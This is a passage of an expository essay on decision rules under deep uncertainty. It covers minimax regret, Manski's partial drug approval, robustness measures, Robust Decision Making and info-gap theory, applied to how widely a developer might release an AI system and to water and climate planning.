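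Manski likes the adaptive rule because it treats each new group of patients as well as possible by the minimax-regret standard, without sacrificing their interests for later groups. It still produces information, since any release to a random share of the population is also an experiment. But minimising the largest regret for each group in turn may not minimise it for all groups together. In 2007, Manski described that larger problem as unsolved.

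### Partial marketing of new drugs

Manski developed the adaptive rule with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. A company that wants to sell a new drug runs three phases of trials on people. The last phase usually takes about three years and involves up to several thousand volunteers, though millions of patients may eventually take the drug. The FDA then approves or rejects the drug, so its permitted use goes from almost nothing to either unlimited or zero.

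If the agency approves a bad drug, doctors may notice the harm and the agency can reverse its decision. If it rejects a good one, the mistake may be permanent, because use stops and nobody collects further data. Short trials make both mistakes more likely, because companies often measure a substitute such as cholesterol instead of the heart attacks that patients care about. Longer trials would help, but drug companies and patients who want early access have tended to push for shorter ones.

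Manski's compromise is to lengthen the final trials until they measure the outcomes that matter, and to allow limited sales while they run. The FDA would give the company a licence to sell up to a fixed quantity of the drug for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Each time new results came in, an expert board would work out how good and how bad the drug could still be, and the FDA would use the minimax-regret formula to set the next limit. The company would earn some revenue during the trial, and some patients would get the drug early. When the trial ended, the FDA would make a longer-term decision, which it could still reverse.

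This would only approximate the adaptive rule, which would assign patients to the drug at random. Under a sales licence, who gets the drug would depend on prices, insurers and doctors. Sicker patients might get it first, for example, which would make the results harder to interpret. Manski also leaves open how the scheme would affect companies' willingness to develop new drugs.

In a later article, also called *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, Manski (2009) argued that better incentives for long studies could limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In his slides on *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, he points to a broadly similar 2012 proposal by Eichler and colleagues for "adaptive licensing".

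A sales licence has a fairly direct counterpart for a hosted AI model, because the developer can count its users and limit their number, but it has none for a model whose weights are public.

### When the bounds come from noisy data

So far, we have assumed that the planner knows the largest possible gain and loss at each stage. In practice, a planner has to estimate them, and the estimates contain random error. Montiel Olea and colleagues study this case.

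Their planner picks a decision rule before seeing the data. The rule assigns a share between 0 and 1 to each possible result. The data are normally distributed around true values that may not identify the sign of the welfare contrast. The planner judges a rule in each state by its expected welfare over the results that state could produce.

Their main example is a government considering a policy that other countries have already tried. It has an estimate of the effect in each of those countries, and assumes that the effects in any two countries differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the countries' characteristics. In the version they calibrate to real data, the effect in the most similar country can differ from the effect at home by at most 18.75, and the estimate for that country has a standard error of 3.9. If the true effect there were +10, the effect at home could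 be anything from −8.75 to +28.75.

**Every rule is admissible.** A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. This weak test usually eliminates foolish rules, but here it eliminates none. Suppose the true effect in the most similar country is zero, so the data would look the same whether the effect at home was positive or negative. A rival rule that treats more people on average does worse if the effect at home is negative, and one that treats fewer does worse if it is positive. A rival that never does worse must therefore treat the same number on average. This holds for a range of true effects, and with normally distributed data, only an identical rule can match the original across that range.

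Even a rule of releasing a system only after a disastrous pilot would be admissible. This depends on the kind of noise in the estimate. If the error could never exceed 1, for example, a sufficiently good estimate would prove that the policy works, and a planner who ignored that proof would be using an inadmissible rule.

**Maximin keeps the status quo whatever the studies show.** Harmful policies can produce encouraging results by chance, so any rule that adopts the policy after encouraging results will sometimes adopt a harmful one. When the policy is harmful, such a rule has lower expected welfare than never adopting. A bigger sample makes this mistake rarer but does not eliminate it. The theorem requires that the status quo can be at its worst in a state where the new policy is no better, and the example with the rival's model does not meet this condition. If both options could be arbitrarily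 bad, every rule would usually tie under maximin, so it would not help choose between the rules either.

**Minimax regret does not always select a single rule.** When the possible difference between countries is less than about 1.25 standard errors, it selects one rule, which is to adopt the policy for everyone if a weighted average of the estimates is positive. Above that limit, infinitely many rules satisfy the criterion. In the calibrated example, the possible difference is 18.75, far above the limit of 4.9.

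The hardest case is when the true effects in all the other countries are zero. The effect at home could then be +18.75 or −18.75, and a planner does best by treating half the population on average, which gives a regret of about 9.4 either way. Any rule that does this and has no larger regret in any other case is optimal. Blending two optimal rules gives another optimal rule, so if there is more than one, there are infinitely many.

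Montiel Olea and colleagues compare two minimax-regret rules, both of which use only the estimate from the most similar country. Under the older rule, the share of people treated rises with the estimate along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1. Under their own rule, it rises in a straight line, from nobody at an estimate of −18.75 to everybody at +18.75. At an estimate of +10, the straight-line rule treats 77 per cent of people and the S-shaped rule 76 per cent, while at +20 they treat 100 and 92 per cent. Two governments that both follow minimax regret could therefore adopt different policies after looking at the same studies.

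The optimal rules also have to randomise for some results, either by treating only a random share of people or by tossing a coin for the whole country. Adopting the policy for everyone whenever the estimate is positive would be simpler, but the largest regret would be about 12.5 instead of 9.4. That regret occurs when the effect is around −4 in the most similar country and around +14.5 at home, because the government then usually rejects a policy that would have worked. A planner could avoid randomising by using an irrelevant detail of the data as the coin, but such a rule would be hard to defend in public.

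### Choosing among the minimax-regret rules

Governments may dislike treating only some people, so Montiel Olea and colleagues look for the optimal rule that treats only some people for the narrowest range of results. They show that this is the straight-line rule, at least among rules that rise symmetrically with the same summary of the data. In the country example, the rule treats everyone or no one whenever the estimated range for the effect at home lies entirely on one side of zero. When it randomises, the share of people it treats is almost exactly what Manski's formula would give if the estimated bounds were the true ones.

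They also compare rules by their profiled regret, which is the largest expected regret when one fact about the world, such as the true effect in the most similar country, is held fixed and everything else can vary. The two rules tie if that effect is zero, which is why ordinary minimax regret cannot separate them. If it is +20, the effect at home must be positive, and the largest regret is about 1.0 under the straight-line rule and 3.5 under the smooth one. In the calibrated example, the straight-line rule has lower profiled regret at every value except zero. With less severe ignorance, the smooth rule can be slightly better for effects close to zero.

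Profiled regret also rules out tossing a fair coin regardless of the data, even though that rule is admissible by the usual test. The coin toss does as well as the optimal rules when the effect in the most similar country is zero, and worse when that effect has any other value.

The same analysis applies to a single study with a hidden bias, which is closer to the situation of an AI developer running a pilot. Suppose a pilot puts the net benefit of full release at +2, with a standard error of 4, and the developer believes that the bias is at most 5 in either direction. The maximum bias is just within the limit of 1.25 standard errors, so the minimax-regret choice is to release to everyone. If a much larger pilot gives the same estimate with a standard error of 1, the possible bias is still 5, which is now well over the limit. Under the straight-line rule, the developer then releases to only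 70 per cent of users.

Better data leads to a smaller release here because the noise in the small pilot already randomized the developer's decision. If the developer had run that pilot many times, it would have released after some runs and withheld after others, even though the true effect was the same each time. The larger pilot removes most of that variation but none of the doubt about the bias, so the developer has to hedge deliberately by releasing less widely.

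## Does minimax regret justify partial release?

Under minimax regret, the best choice in the running example is to release the system to 37.5 per cent of users. A developer could cite this result to defend a partial release.

1. The developer can divide the release, giving the system to any share of its possible users.
2. Harm and benefit both grow in proportion to that share.
3. The largest possible harm and the largest possible benefit are finite, and the developer can say what they are.
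4. The developer should make its largest regret as small as possible.
5. The list of options is fixed.

If it is also unknown whether release would raise or lower welfare, it follows that the developer should release to some users but not to all. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. For AI systems, the premises of proportional harm and agreed bounds are the hardest to defend.

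### Releases that cannot be divided

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose how many people get them. Its largest regret is 60 if it withholds them and 100 if it publishes, so minimax regret favours withholding. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result that, for a planner who can neither divide people between the two options nor randomise, the smallest achievable maximum regret is the lesser of the largest gain and the largest loss. This is always more than a planner who can divide people would face, and here it is 60 instead of 37.5.

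The developer can bring its maximum expected regret back to 37.5 by publishing with a probability of 0.375. Its expected regret is then 0.375 × 100 = 37.5 if the system is harmful and 0.625 × 60 = 37.5 if it is beneficial. But after the draw, either everyone has the model or no one does, and the regret can be as high as 100. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies a criterion that penalises such gambles by averaging the square of regret. By that measure, the lottery's worst case is 3,750, compared with about 1,406 for a release to 37.5 per cent of users.

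A developer that cannot limit the number of users may still be able to limit what the model can do. Manski has studied a similar problem with drug doses. Trials of cancer drugs often compare the highest tolerable dose with no drug. If benefits and side effects both rise with the dose, the results put bounds on the effects of untested doses in between, and a doctor who uses minimax regret will sometimes prescribe an intermediate dose. The smaller versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI published first are roughly equivalent to intermediate doses. In the running example, a weakened model worth +30 or −50 has a largest regret of 50, which is lower than the largest regret from withholding. If the weakening reduced the harm only to −70, a developer using minimax regret would withhold the model.

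### Harm that does not grow in proportion

Suppose the full harm of 100 occurs as soon as anyone has the system, because one attacker is enough to cause it. Any release, partial or full, then has a largest regret of 100, while withholding still has a largest regret of 60, so withholding minimizes the largest regret.

If the figures are swapped, so that the possible gain is 100 and the possible harm is 60, withholding has a largest regret of 100. Every share from 40 per cent upwards has a largest regret of 60, because the harm is the same however many people have the system. Among those shares, full release does equally well if the effects are bad and better if they are good, so the developer releases fully, and neither version supports partial release.

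A sudden jump in harm weakens the argument for partial release more than a smooth rise that is out of proportion to the share released. If harm rises smoothly, a partial release still minimizes the maximum regret, though the best share can be very different from what it would be if harm were proportional.

| How the harm of 100 arises | Share released | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 37.5% | 37.5 |
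| In full with the first user | 0 | 60 |
| In full once more than 20% have access | 20% | 48 |
| From one dangerous user per million, with 10 million possible users | 8% | 55 |
| In proportion to the square of the share | 53% | 28 |

The dangerous-user case is the most worrying. Eight per cent of 10 million is about 800,000 people. If the system is harmful, a random group of that size has about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one person who would cause the catastrophe. The rule's largest regret is only slightly below the 60 that comes from withholding.

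If harm grows with the square of the share released, a small release gives up little safety, so minimax regret favours a larger one. The harm from reports of software flaws might grow this way, since volunteers can cope with a few reports each week but not with hundreds.

The developer also has to know where any threshold lies. If it could be anywhere between the first user and the last, the worst case is a threshold at the first user, and a developer following the rule would again withhold the tool. Benefits can have thresholds too. If software became safer only once every defender had the tool, a partial release would risk the harm with no chance of the benefit.

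### Who sets the worst case

With a largest gain of 60 and proportional effects, the share depends on the assumed worst loss as follows.

| Worst loss | Share released | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 56.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 59.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006% | just under 60 |

As the worst loss grows, the share tends to zero and the largest regret approaches 60, so the advantage over withholding disappears. If nobody can put a limit on the loss, only withholding has a finite largest regret. If there is a limit on the loss but none on the gain, only full release does. With no limit on either, every option has an infinite largest regret and the rule cannot rank them. For this reason, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) assumes that payoffs have an upper limit.

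The share of users who get access under minimax regret depends heavily on the bound placed on losses. If one unit of welfare stands for a million lives, a beneficial system saves 60 million people, while human extinction would kill about 8 billion, a loss of 8,000 units. With that loss as the bound, the share falls to 0.74 per cent, or about 74,000 of 10 million possible users. If the planner also counts a thousand future people for everyone now alive, only about 75 users get access.

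These tiny releases make little sense, because extinction cannot be partial. If a single user could cause it, extinction is a threshold harm, and minimax regret leads to no release. If the probability of extinction instead equals the share of users with access, a release to 0.74 per cent of users means accepting a 0.74 per cent chance of extinction in the harmful state.

Someone who favours release can also add an extreme state, in which the system might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. The largest gain is then also 8,000, and the share of users who get the system goes back up to one half. A person who accepts the pandemic state but thinks the system could do at most 100 units of harm would release to almost 99 per cent of users. Testing cannot easily settle the disagreement because none of these outcomes has happened. A developer that sets its own bounds also has revenue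 at stake.

Manski assumes only that bounds exist and gives no general procedure for setting them. He has written that "an assumption is credible to the degree that someone thinks it so". He advises starting with weak assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, then adding stronger ones and reporting how the answer changes. A developer might start by assuming only that the loss cannot exceed 10,000, which gives a share of 0.6 per cent. If it then assumes that it could withdraw access in time to keep the loss below 1,000, the share rises to 5.7 per cent. Critics could see that the increase comes entirely from the assumption about withdrawal and dispute it directly.

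Another difficulty is that minimax regret gives a barely possible state as much influence as a likely one. One remedy is to use a range of credences and minimise the largest expected regret across it. In the running example, this means a 37.5 per cent release if the range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.625, no release if the whole range is below 0.625, and full release if the whole range is above it. In the extinction case, the developer would release to 0.74 per cent of users until it could show that the probability of the harmful state was below 0.74 per cent, and would then release to everyone.

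Halpern and Leung suggest a more gradual method, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence and multiplies its regret by that weight. Suppose a test result is 100 times as probable if the system is beneficial as if it would cause extinction. The loss of 8,000 then counts as 80, and the share rises from 0.74 per cent to 43 per cent. This may be too large a change, because a developer that started with even odds and maximised expected welfare would still withhold the system after the same test. The remaining 1 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh the likely benefit.

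### Why minimise regret?

Manski argues for minimax regret on the grounds that a small maximum regret keeps a policy close to the best one in every state. Stoye (2011) supports a more formal argument by showing that minimax regret differs from maximin in satisfying the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The axiom requires, roughly, that the ranking of options not depend on the chance that an event outside the decision maker's control will make the choice irrelevant.

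Maximin can violate this axiom because it depends on losses that no choice can prevent, such as the extra loss of 150 in the example of the rival's model.

The reason for comparing each option with the best one in each state is less clear. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) also examines a rule called maximin joy, which compares each option with the worst one available. If the system in the running example is beneficial, withholding is the worst option, and releasing to a share δ of users beats it by 60δ. If the system is harmful, full release is the worst, and releasing to a share δ beats it by 100(1 − δ). The smaller of these two gains is largest when δ is 0.625, so maximin joy also recommends a partial release, but to 62.5 per cent of users instead of the 37.5 per cent recommended by minimax regret.

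The two rules rest on nearly the same axioms. Puppe and Schlag show that these axioms single out one rule only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. In the running example, payoffs run from −100 to 0 in the harmful state and from 0 to +60 in the beneficial one, so they meet only at zero. If no other payoffs are possible, a developer could ignore one of the two states completely and still satisfy every axiom. Even a small overlap would be enough for the axioms to single out one rule, for instance if some choice could produce a modest gain in the harmful state.

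Minimax regret also gives a unit of harm caused the same weight as a unit of benefit forgone, while many institutions give harm more weight. Manski describes the usual practice with medical trials, in which doctors keep the existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. He argues in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that such deference can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations. A developer that agrees with the institutions can also give harm more weight. The share falls to 23 per cent if it counts harm double, and to 11 per cent if it counts harm five times over. The developer withholds completely only if it refuses to risk any harm for any benefit.

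### Options that nobody chooses

Adding an option that minimax regret does not select can still change which option it selects. Suppose the developer cannot divide its releases, and the options have the following values.

| Policy | Harmful state | Beneficial state | Largest regret without full release on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Limited release | −6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
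| Full release | −26 | 9 | – | 26 |

When the only options are withholding and limited release, minimax regret selects withholding. Adding full release raises the best payoff in the beneficial state from 5 to 9. The largest regret from withholding then rises to 9, so minimax regret selects limited release instead. It would never select full release, which has a largest regret of 26.

The developer would then respond to a law against full release by cancelling its limited release, even though it was not going to release fully anyway.

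Divided releases have the same problem. Halpern and Leung show that adding a third option, with twice the gains and losses of an existing one, can reverse the ranking of the other two. If the running example also includes a version without safeguards, worth +120 or −200, releasing the ordinary version to 75 per cent of users has a largest regret of 75, and no other policy has a smaller one. The recommended share doubles because of a reckless option that the developer may not intend to use, so a developer could justify a wider release just by listing such an option.

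The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought it very serious that an undesirable option could influence the choice among the others, and the game theorist Ken Binmore has since agreed. The economist Amartya Sen doubted that such a consistency condition can settle anything without considering the context of the choice. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, replies that what matters is the effect on welfare, and that dependence on undesirable options never forces a planner to choose a dominated one. That is true, but neither withholding nor limited release is dominated here, so his reply does not explain why the developer should switch between them.

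Defenders of minimax regret have a better answer in this example, which is that an option that reveals a larger possible loss is arguably relevant even if nobody chooses it. With full release on the list, the developer can see that withholding could mean forgoing a benefit of 9 rather than 5. This answer is convincing when the developer had overlooked a real option, but much less so when someone has added the option to change the result.

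*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early axiomatic study of rules for choosing without probabilities, and Puppe and Schlag extend its results. Under minimax regret, an added option can change the ranking of the others only if it is better than all of them in at least one state. Maximin satisfies the stronger condition that added options never change the ranking, but it violates the independence axiom. Given the other axioms, no rule can fully satisfy both that condition and independence.

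Expected-value maximisation satisfies both but violates one of the other axioms. If the developer thinks some states are more probable than others, relabelling the states can change its choice. If it gives every state the same probability, its choice depends on how finely the states are divided. For example, splitting the "harmful" column into phishing and an attack on a power grid would lower the probability of the beneficial state from a half to a third.

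Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats changing one's choice when options are added as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity. On this view, a developer whose choice between policies depends on which others are available shows that it has no single probability to work with. This explains the developer's behaviour but does not show that it is wise.

### Unequal access

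Even if all five premises held, a partial release would still be open to the objection that it treats identical people differently. Manski grants that his welfare calculation does not address this objection, because the principle of equal treatment concerns the action itself rather than its consequences.

His reply that everyone has the same chance beforehand holds only if users are chosen by lottery. Anthropic did not choose the members of Project Glasswing that way, and a company that admits paying customers first gives others no chance of early access. Selection without a lottery can still be fair if the people selected differ from others in a relevant way. Someone who maintains widely used software has a stronger claim to a tool for finding flaws than a random applicant, and is probably less likely to misuse it. But the figure of 37.5 per cent assumes that each group of users is typical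 of the whole population, so a developer that picks its users carefully has to estimate the benefits and harms for that group separately.

A lottery also equalises only the chance of access. Someone who never entered the draw can still be harmed, for example if a user of the system attacks their server. Treating everyone alike both before and after a draw requires a single draw for the whole population, which releases the system to everyone or to no one. That brings back the risk of losing the full 100, which partial release was supposed to prevent.

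## Robustness across many futures

Under minimax regret, people who disagree about the largest possible gain or loss will disagree about how widely to release an AI system. Analysts of water supply, energy and climate policy often start with a proposed plan instead, simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. People who disagree then only have to argue about whether those conditions are likely.

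Robust Decision Making, the best-known method of this kind, comes from the American research institute RAND. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed the answer that people can use a model to find out what would make a plan fail without believing the model's forecasts.

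### The method step by step

Suppose a developer is thinking of releasing a model that finds software flaws. The people involved begin by listing their goals, the options, the things they don't know and the relationships that connect all of these. They do not have to agree on any probabilities. Say that the goal is to avoid a loss, and that two things are unknown. One is r, the share of vulnerable machines that owners repair before attackers reach them. The other is k, the share of the harm that attackers would do anyway with a rival's model. As an invented but simple relationship, let full release be worth

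60r − 100(1 − r)(1 − k).

This is +60 if owners repair every machine in time, and −100 if they repair none and no rival offers a similar tool. The two states of the running example are now the ends of a range.

Next, the analysts test full release in 121 futures, one for each combination of r and k when both take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Full release makes a loss in 48 of them, or 40 per cent.

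The analysts then look for a simple description of the failures, a step called scenario discovery. An algorithm searches ranges of the uncertain factors for a block of futures that contains most of the failures and little else. Here, full release fails in 34 of the 36 futures in the block where r and k are both 0.5 or less, and those 34 failures are 71 per cent of its total. Extending the block to values of k up to 0.8 raises that share to 94 per cent, but full release succeeds in one in six of the futures in the larger block. This pattern is easy to see on a graph when there are only two factors, so the algorithm is more useful when there are many, such as twenty.

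Knowing where an option fails often suggests how to improve it. Suppose the developer gives software maintainers early access and pays for their time, which raises r by 0.2 (up to the maximum of 1) and costs 5 in every future. The number of failures falls from 48 to 34, and all the remaining failures are in futures where r would have been 0.4 or less without early access. The analysts can then search for failures and revise the option again. Releasing to fewer users would not remove any failures, because when effects are proportional to the number of users, a smaller release reduces a loss but never turns it into a gain.

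Finally, the analysts show what each option gives up. The head start reduces the worst loss from 100 to 73 and the best gain from 60 to 55, while withholding rules out both losses and gains. The analysts can then bring in probabilities. If we weight the futures equally within each region, full release loses about 41 on average inside the smaller block and gains about 25 outside it. A developer that maximises expected welfare and is choosing between full release and withholding should therefore withhold if it puts the chance of being inside the block above about 37 per cent. This threshold is close to the minimax-regret share only by coincidence. I think experts could judge whether the future lies inside the block better than they could judge whether the system is "beneficial", because the first question involves two things that they can study separately.

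### Two applications

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In a study completed in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river used Robust Decision Making to test how they manage it. They combined many sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 possible futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

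Using scenario discovery, the planners found that the lower part of the basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average during an eight-year drought fell below 13 million. They noted that such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so they were not far-fetched. They then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination, and compared how much each package improved reliability and how much it cost.

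*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an application to climate policy. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert asked whether subsidies for energy-saving technology are a useful addition to a carbon tax. Their model had far too many combinations of inputs to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. They then varied the five inputs that mattered most and compared the policies by regret.

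The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the probabilities that would favour each policy, and found the combined policy preferable when severe climate damage and such an economy were both at least moderately likely. Analysts finish a study like this by searching for counterexamples among the combinations of assumptions they left out.

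### Four measures of robustness

Lempert and colleagues, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, write that the method "does not determine the best strategy". The usual advice is then to choose a robust policy, but people who give this advice mean at least four different things by "robust".

Some analysts use "robust" for the policy that maximin selects, and others for the one that minimax regret selects. A third group sets a target and counts the share of futures in which each policy meets it. This approach follows the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in the 1950s that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A fourth measure, the info-gap radius, is how far the truth can be from a best estimate before the policy misses its target.

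The table applies the first three measures to the 121 futures above, leaving out the head start.

| Share released | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Futures with a loss of 10 or less, or none | Futures with a gain of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | −10 | 54 | 100% | 0% |
| 37.5% | −37.5 | 37.5 | 78% | 36% |
| 100% | −100 | 100 | 68% | 51% |

Maximin and minimax regret make the same choices as they did with two states. If the target is to lose no more than 10, withholding and a 10 per cent release tie for best, but if the target is to gain at least 10, full release does best. A developer could therefore call any of these four policies the robust one by choosing a measure and target that favour it. Counting the futures in which a policy meets its target also ignores the size of a failure, so under a loss limit of 10, a loss of 11 counts the same as a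 loss of 100.

### Counting futures without probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a measure of robustness may be a probability measure under another name. In the example, full release avoids a loss in 60 per cent of the 121 futures, but that figure depends on letting r run evenly from 0 to 1. An analyst who thinks that owners will never repair more than half the machines in time would run only the lower values and find that full release fails in 71 per cent of futures. One who runs only the values from 0.5 upwards would find that it fails in 8 per cent. Without mentioning probability, each analyst has in effect assigned a probability of zero to the futures left out.

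Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the worry may be answerable. I think it doesn't apply to part of the method. The finding that full release mostly fails when r and k are both 0.5 or less comes from the model, and adding more futures elsewhere would not change it. The worry also mostly doesn't apply to maximum regret, which depends only on the extreme futures.

They also ask why anyone should settle for a policy that is good enough in many futures instead of looking for the best one. Their answer draws on approval voting, in which each voter marks every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most marks wins. If each future is treated as a voter, the most robust policy is the one that is acceptable in the most futures. However, the result depends on which futures the analyst includes, just as an election result depends on who may vote.

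### When the measures disagree

The different measures might still lead to the same choice in practice. McPhail, Maier and colleagues tested this on three water systems in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the plans in the same order.

One study compared 72 plans for expanding Adelaide's water supply across 125 scenarios. Maximin and minimax regret ranked only 46 per cent of pairs of plans the same way. For flood protection at Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 scenarios, the two measures agreed on 98 per cent of pairs. Agreement was lower in Adelaide because many of the plans there met demand in no year of the worst scenario. Maximin uses only the results from that scenario, so it ranked those plans as equal, while other measures could still rank them differently. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from ties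 rather than reversed rankings.

Some measures also ranked plans in almost opposite orders. One measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median performance in the worse half of the scenarios. It agreed with minimax regret on 97 per cent of pairs of plans for flooding at Lake Como, but on only 6 per cent for irrigation from the same lake. McPhail and colleagues trace the disagreement to the loss of snowmelt, which affects the plans unevenly. The measure rewards consistency, so a plan that performed equally badly in every scenario would get a perfect score, as would withholding an AI system in the running example.

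Minimax regret agreed more closely with a plain average that gives every scenario the same weight. In all five comparisons, the two methods ranked at least 89 per cent of pairs of plans the same way, though they could still differ on which plan comes top. In these cases, a planner who rejected probabilities and used minimax regret would have ranked most plans much as one who treated all the scenarios as equally likely.

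*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared four measures of robustness, two based on regret and two on targets, for water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. It found that the choice of measure led to substantially different plans. The utilities wanted reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions on water use to be needed less than 20 per cent of the time, and the worst-case cost to stay under a limit (Reed and Herman, 2016, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*). Only one of the four measures, which counted the futures where a plan met all these requirements together, picked a plan that satisfied the utilities.

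The winning measure had the utilities' requirements built into it, which makes this result less surprising. But it shows that a plan can do well on regret and still be unacceptable to the people who have to run it. Reed and Herman also found that growth in demand affected whether plans succeeded more than rainfall and river flow did, so an analyst who varied only the climate would have missed the main cause of failure.

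*How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) compares five robustness measures on a policy for Europe's energy system and recommends using several. This is sensible if the measures mostly agree, or if their disagreement reveals something about the options. In the AI example, the measures disagree because the developer has not decided how to trade losses against gains, and a fifth measure would not help the developer decide.

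### Info-gap and the best estimate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for problems where nobody can say how wrong an estimate might be. The decision maker starts from a best estimate, sets a minimum requirement, and works out how wrong the estimate could be before each policy fails to meet that requirement. The most robust policy is the one that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimate is that full release is worth +20, and the true value may be lower by as much as h. Releasing to a share δ of users is then worth at least δ(20 − h). If the requirement is to avoid a loss, every positive share tolerates an error of 20. If a loss of 10 is acceptable, the requirement is

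δ(20 − h) ≥ −10, so h can be as large as 20 + 10/δ.

If the developer insists on a gain of 10, the same calculation gives 20 − 10/δ.

| Share released | Tolerated error, no loss allowed | Tolerated error, loss of 10 allowed | Tolerated error, gain of 10 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 120 | Fails at the best estimate |
| 25% | 20 | 60 | Fails at the best estimate |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
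| 100% | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Small releases are more robust if the developer can accept a loss, and large ones are more robust if it requires a gain. But the table omits withholding, which is worth 0 however wrong the estimate is. Withholding therefore tolerates any error in the first two cases but cannot meet the requirement in the third. A developer that only maximised the tolerated error would never choose a partial release, because it would withhold if it could accept an outcome of zero and release fully if it could not.

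To get a partial release from info-gap, the developer has to choose how large an error to tolerate and then release as widely as that allows. For example, it might require the loss to stay within 10 even if the estimate is too high by 120, which would make the true value of full release −100. The widest release that meets this requirement is 10 per cent.

The standard criticism of info-gap is that it explores possibilities close to an estimate that is probably badly wrong. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, who has made this criticism most forcefully, has called info-gap "voodoo decision theory". McPhail and colleagues left it out of their comparison for the same reason, arguing that a measure centred on one expected future is unsuited to deep uncertainty.

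The objection is serious when the sign of the welfare contrast is unknown, because a best estimate of +20 already assumes that the effect is good. If a second analyst's best estimate is −20, a release of any size would cause a loss even if that estimate is exactly right. With a loss of 10 allowed, a 10 per cent release would stay within the limit if the second estimate were wrong by up to 80. A release to half of users would leave no room for error, and full release would exceed the limit even with no error. The two analysts would agree that smaller releases are safer, but not on whether full release is acceptable.

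Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is a version of maximin. Ben-Haim replies that it is not a worst-case analysis, because the worst case is often unknown and may be unlimited. Info-gap needs no limit on how bad things could get, and it aims only for an outcome that is good enough. He and two co-authors defend "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" as a reasonable alternative to maximising utility. His defenders add that a poor estimate may still be the best available, so it is worth knowing how wrong it can be before the plan fails.

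This reply has some force against minimax regret, which depends heavily on the assumed worst loss. But it does not provide the missing estimate or help a developer judge whether a tolerance of 30 is large, since that depends on how large the errors in such estimates usually are.

### One hundred climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies minimax regret across 100 models of climate economics. The models combine parts of earlier ones: five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

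For each of 100 models, they computed the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were true, then calculated the regret of each of these candidate policies in all 100 models. They used probabilities to average over uncertain parameters within each model, but assigned no probabilities to the models themselves.

The minimax-regret policy, the candidate with the smallest maximum regret, reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidates take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C overall and at most 2.6°C within any one of the 100 models. Across all the candidates, peak warming reaches as much as 5°C.

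The cuts are rapid because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The highest regrets occur mostly in models where warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, but minimax regret gives that possibility full weight however unlikely it is.

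Rennels and colleagues also computed a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every model. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to aversion to regret. I doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they report that the candidate with the smallest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights, ranking policies by average regret is the same as ranking them by average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model does not depend on the policy chosen. Aversion to regret therefore cannot explain the gap between that candidate and the equal-weights policy. The gap may exist because they optimised the equal-weights policy afresh but picked the candidate from the list of 100. The date of zero emissions may also exaggerate small differences between paths.

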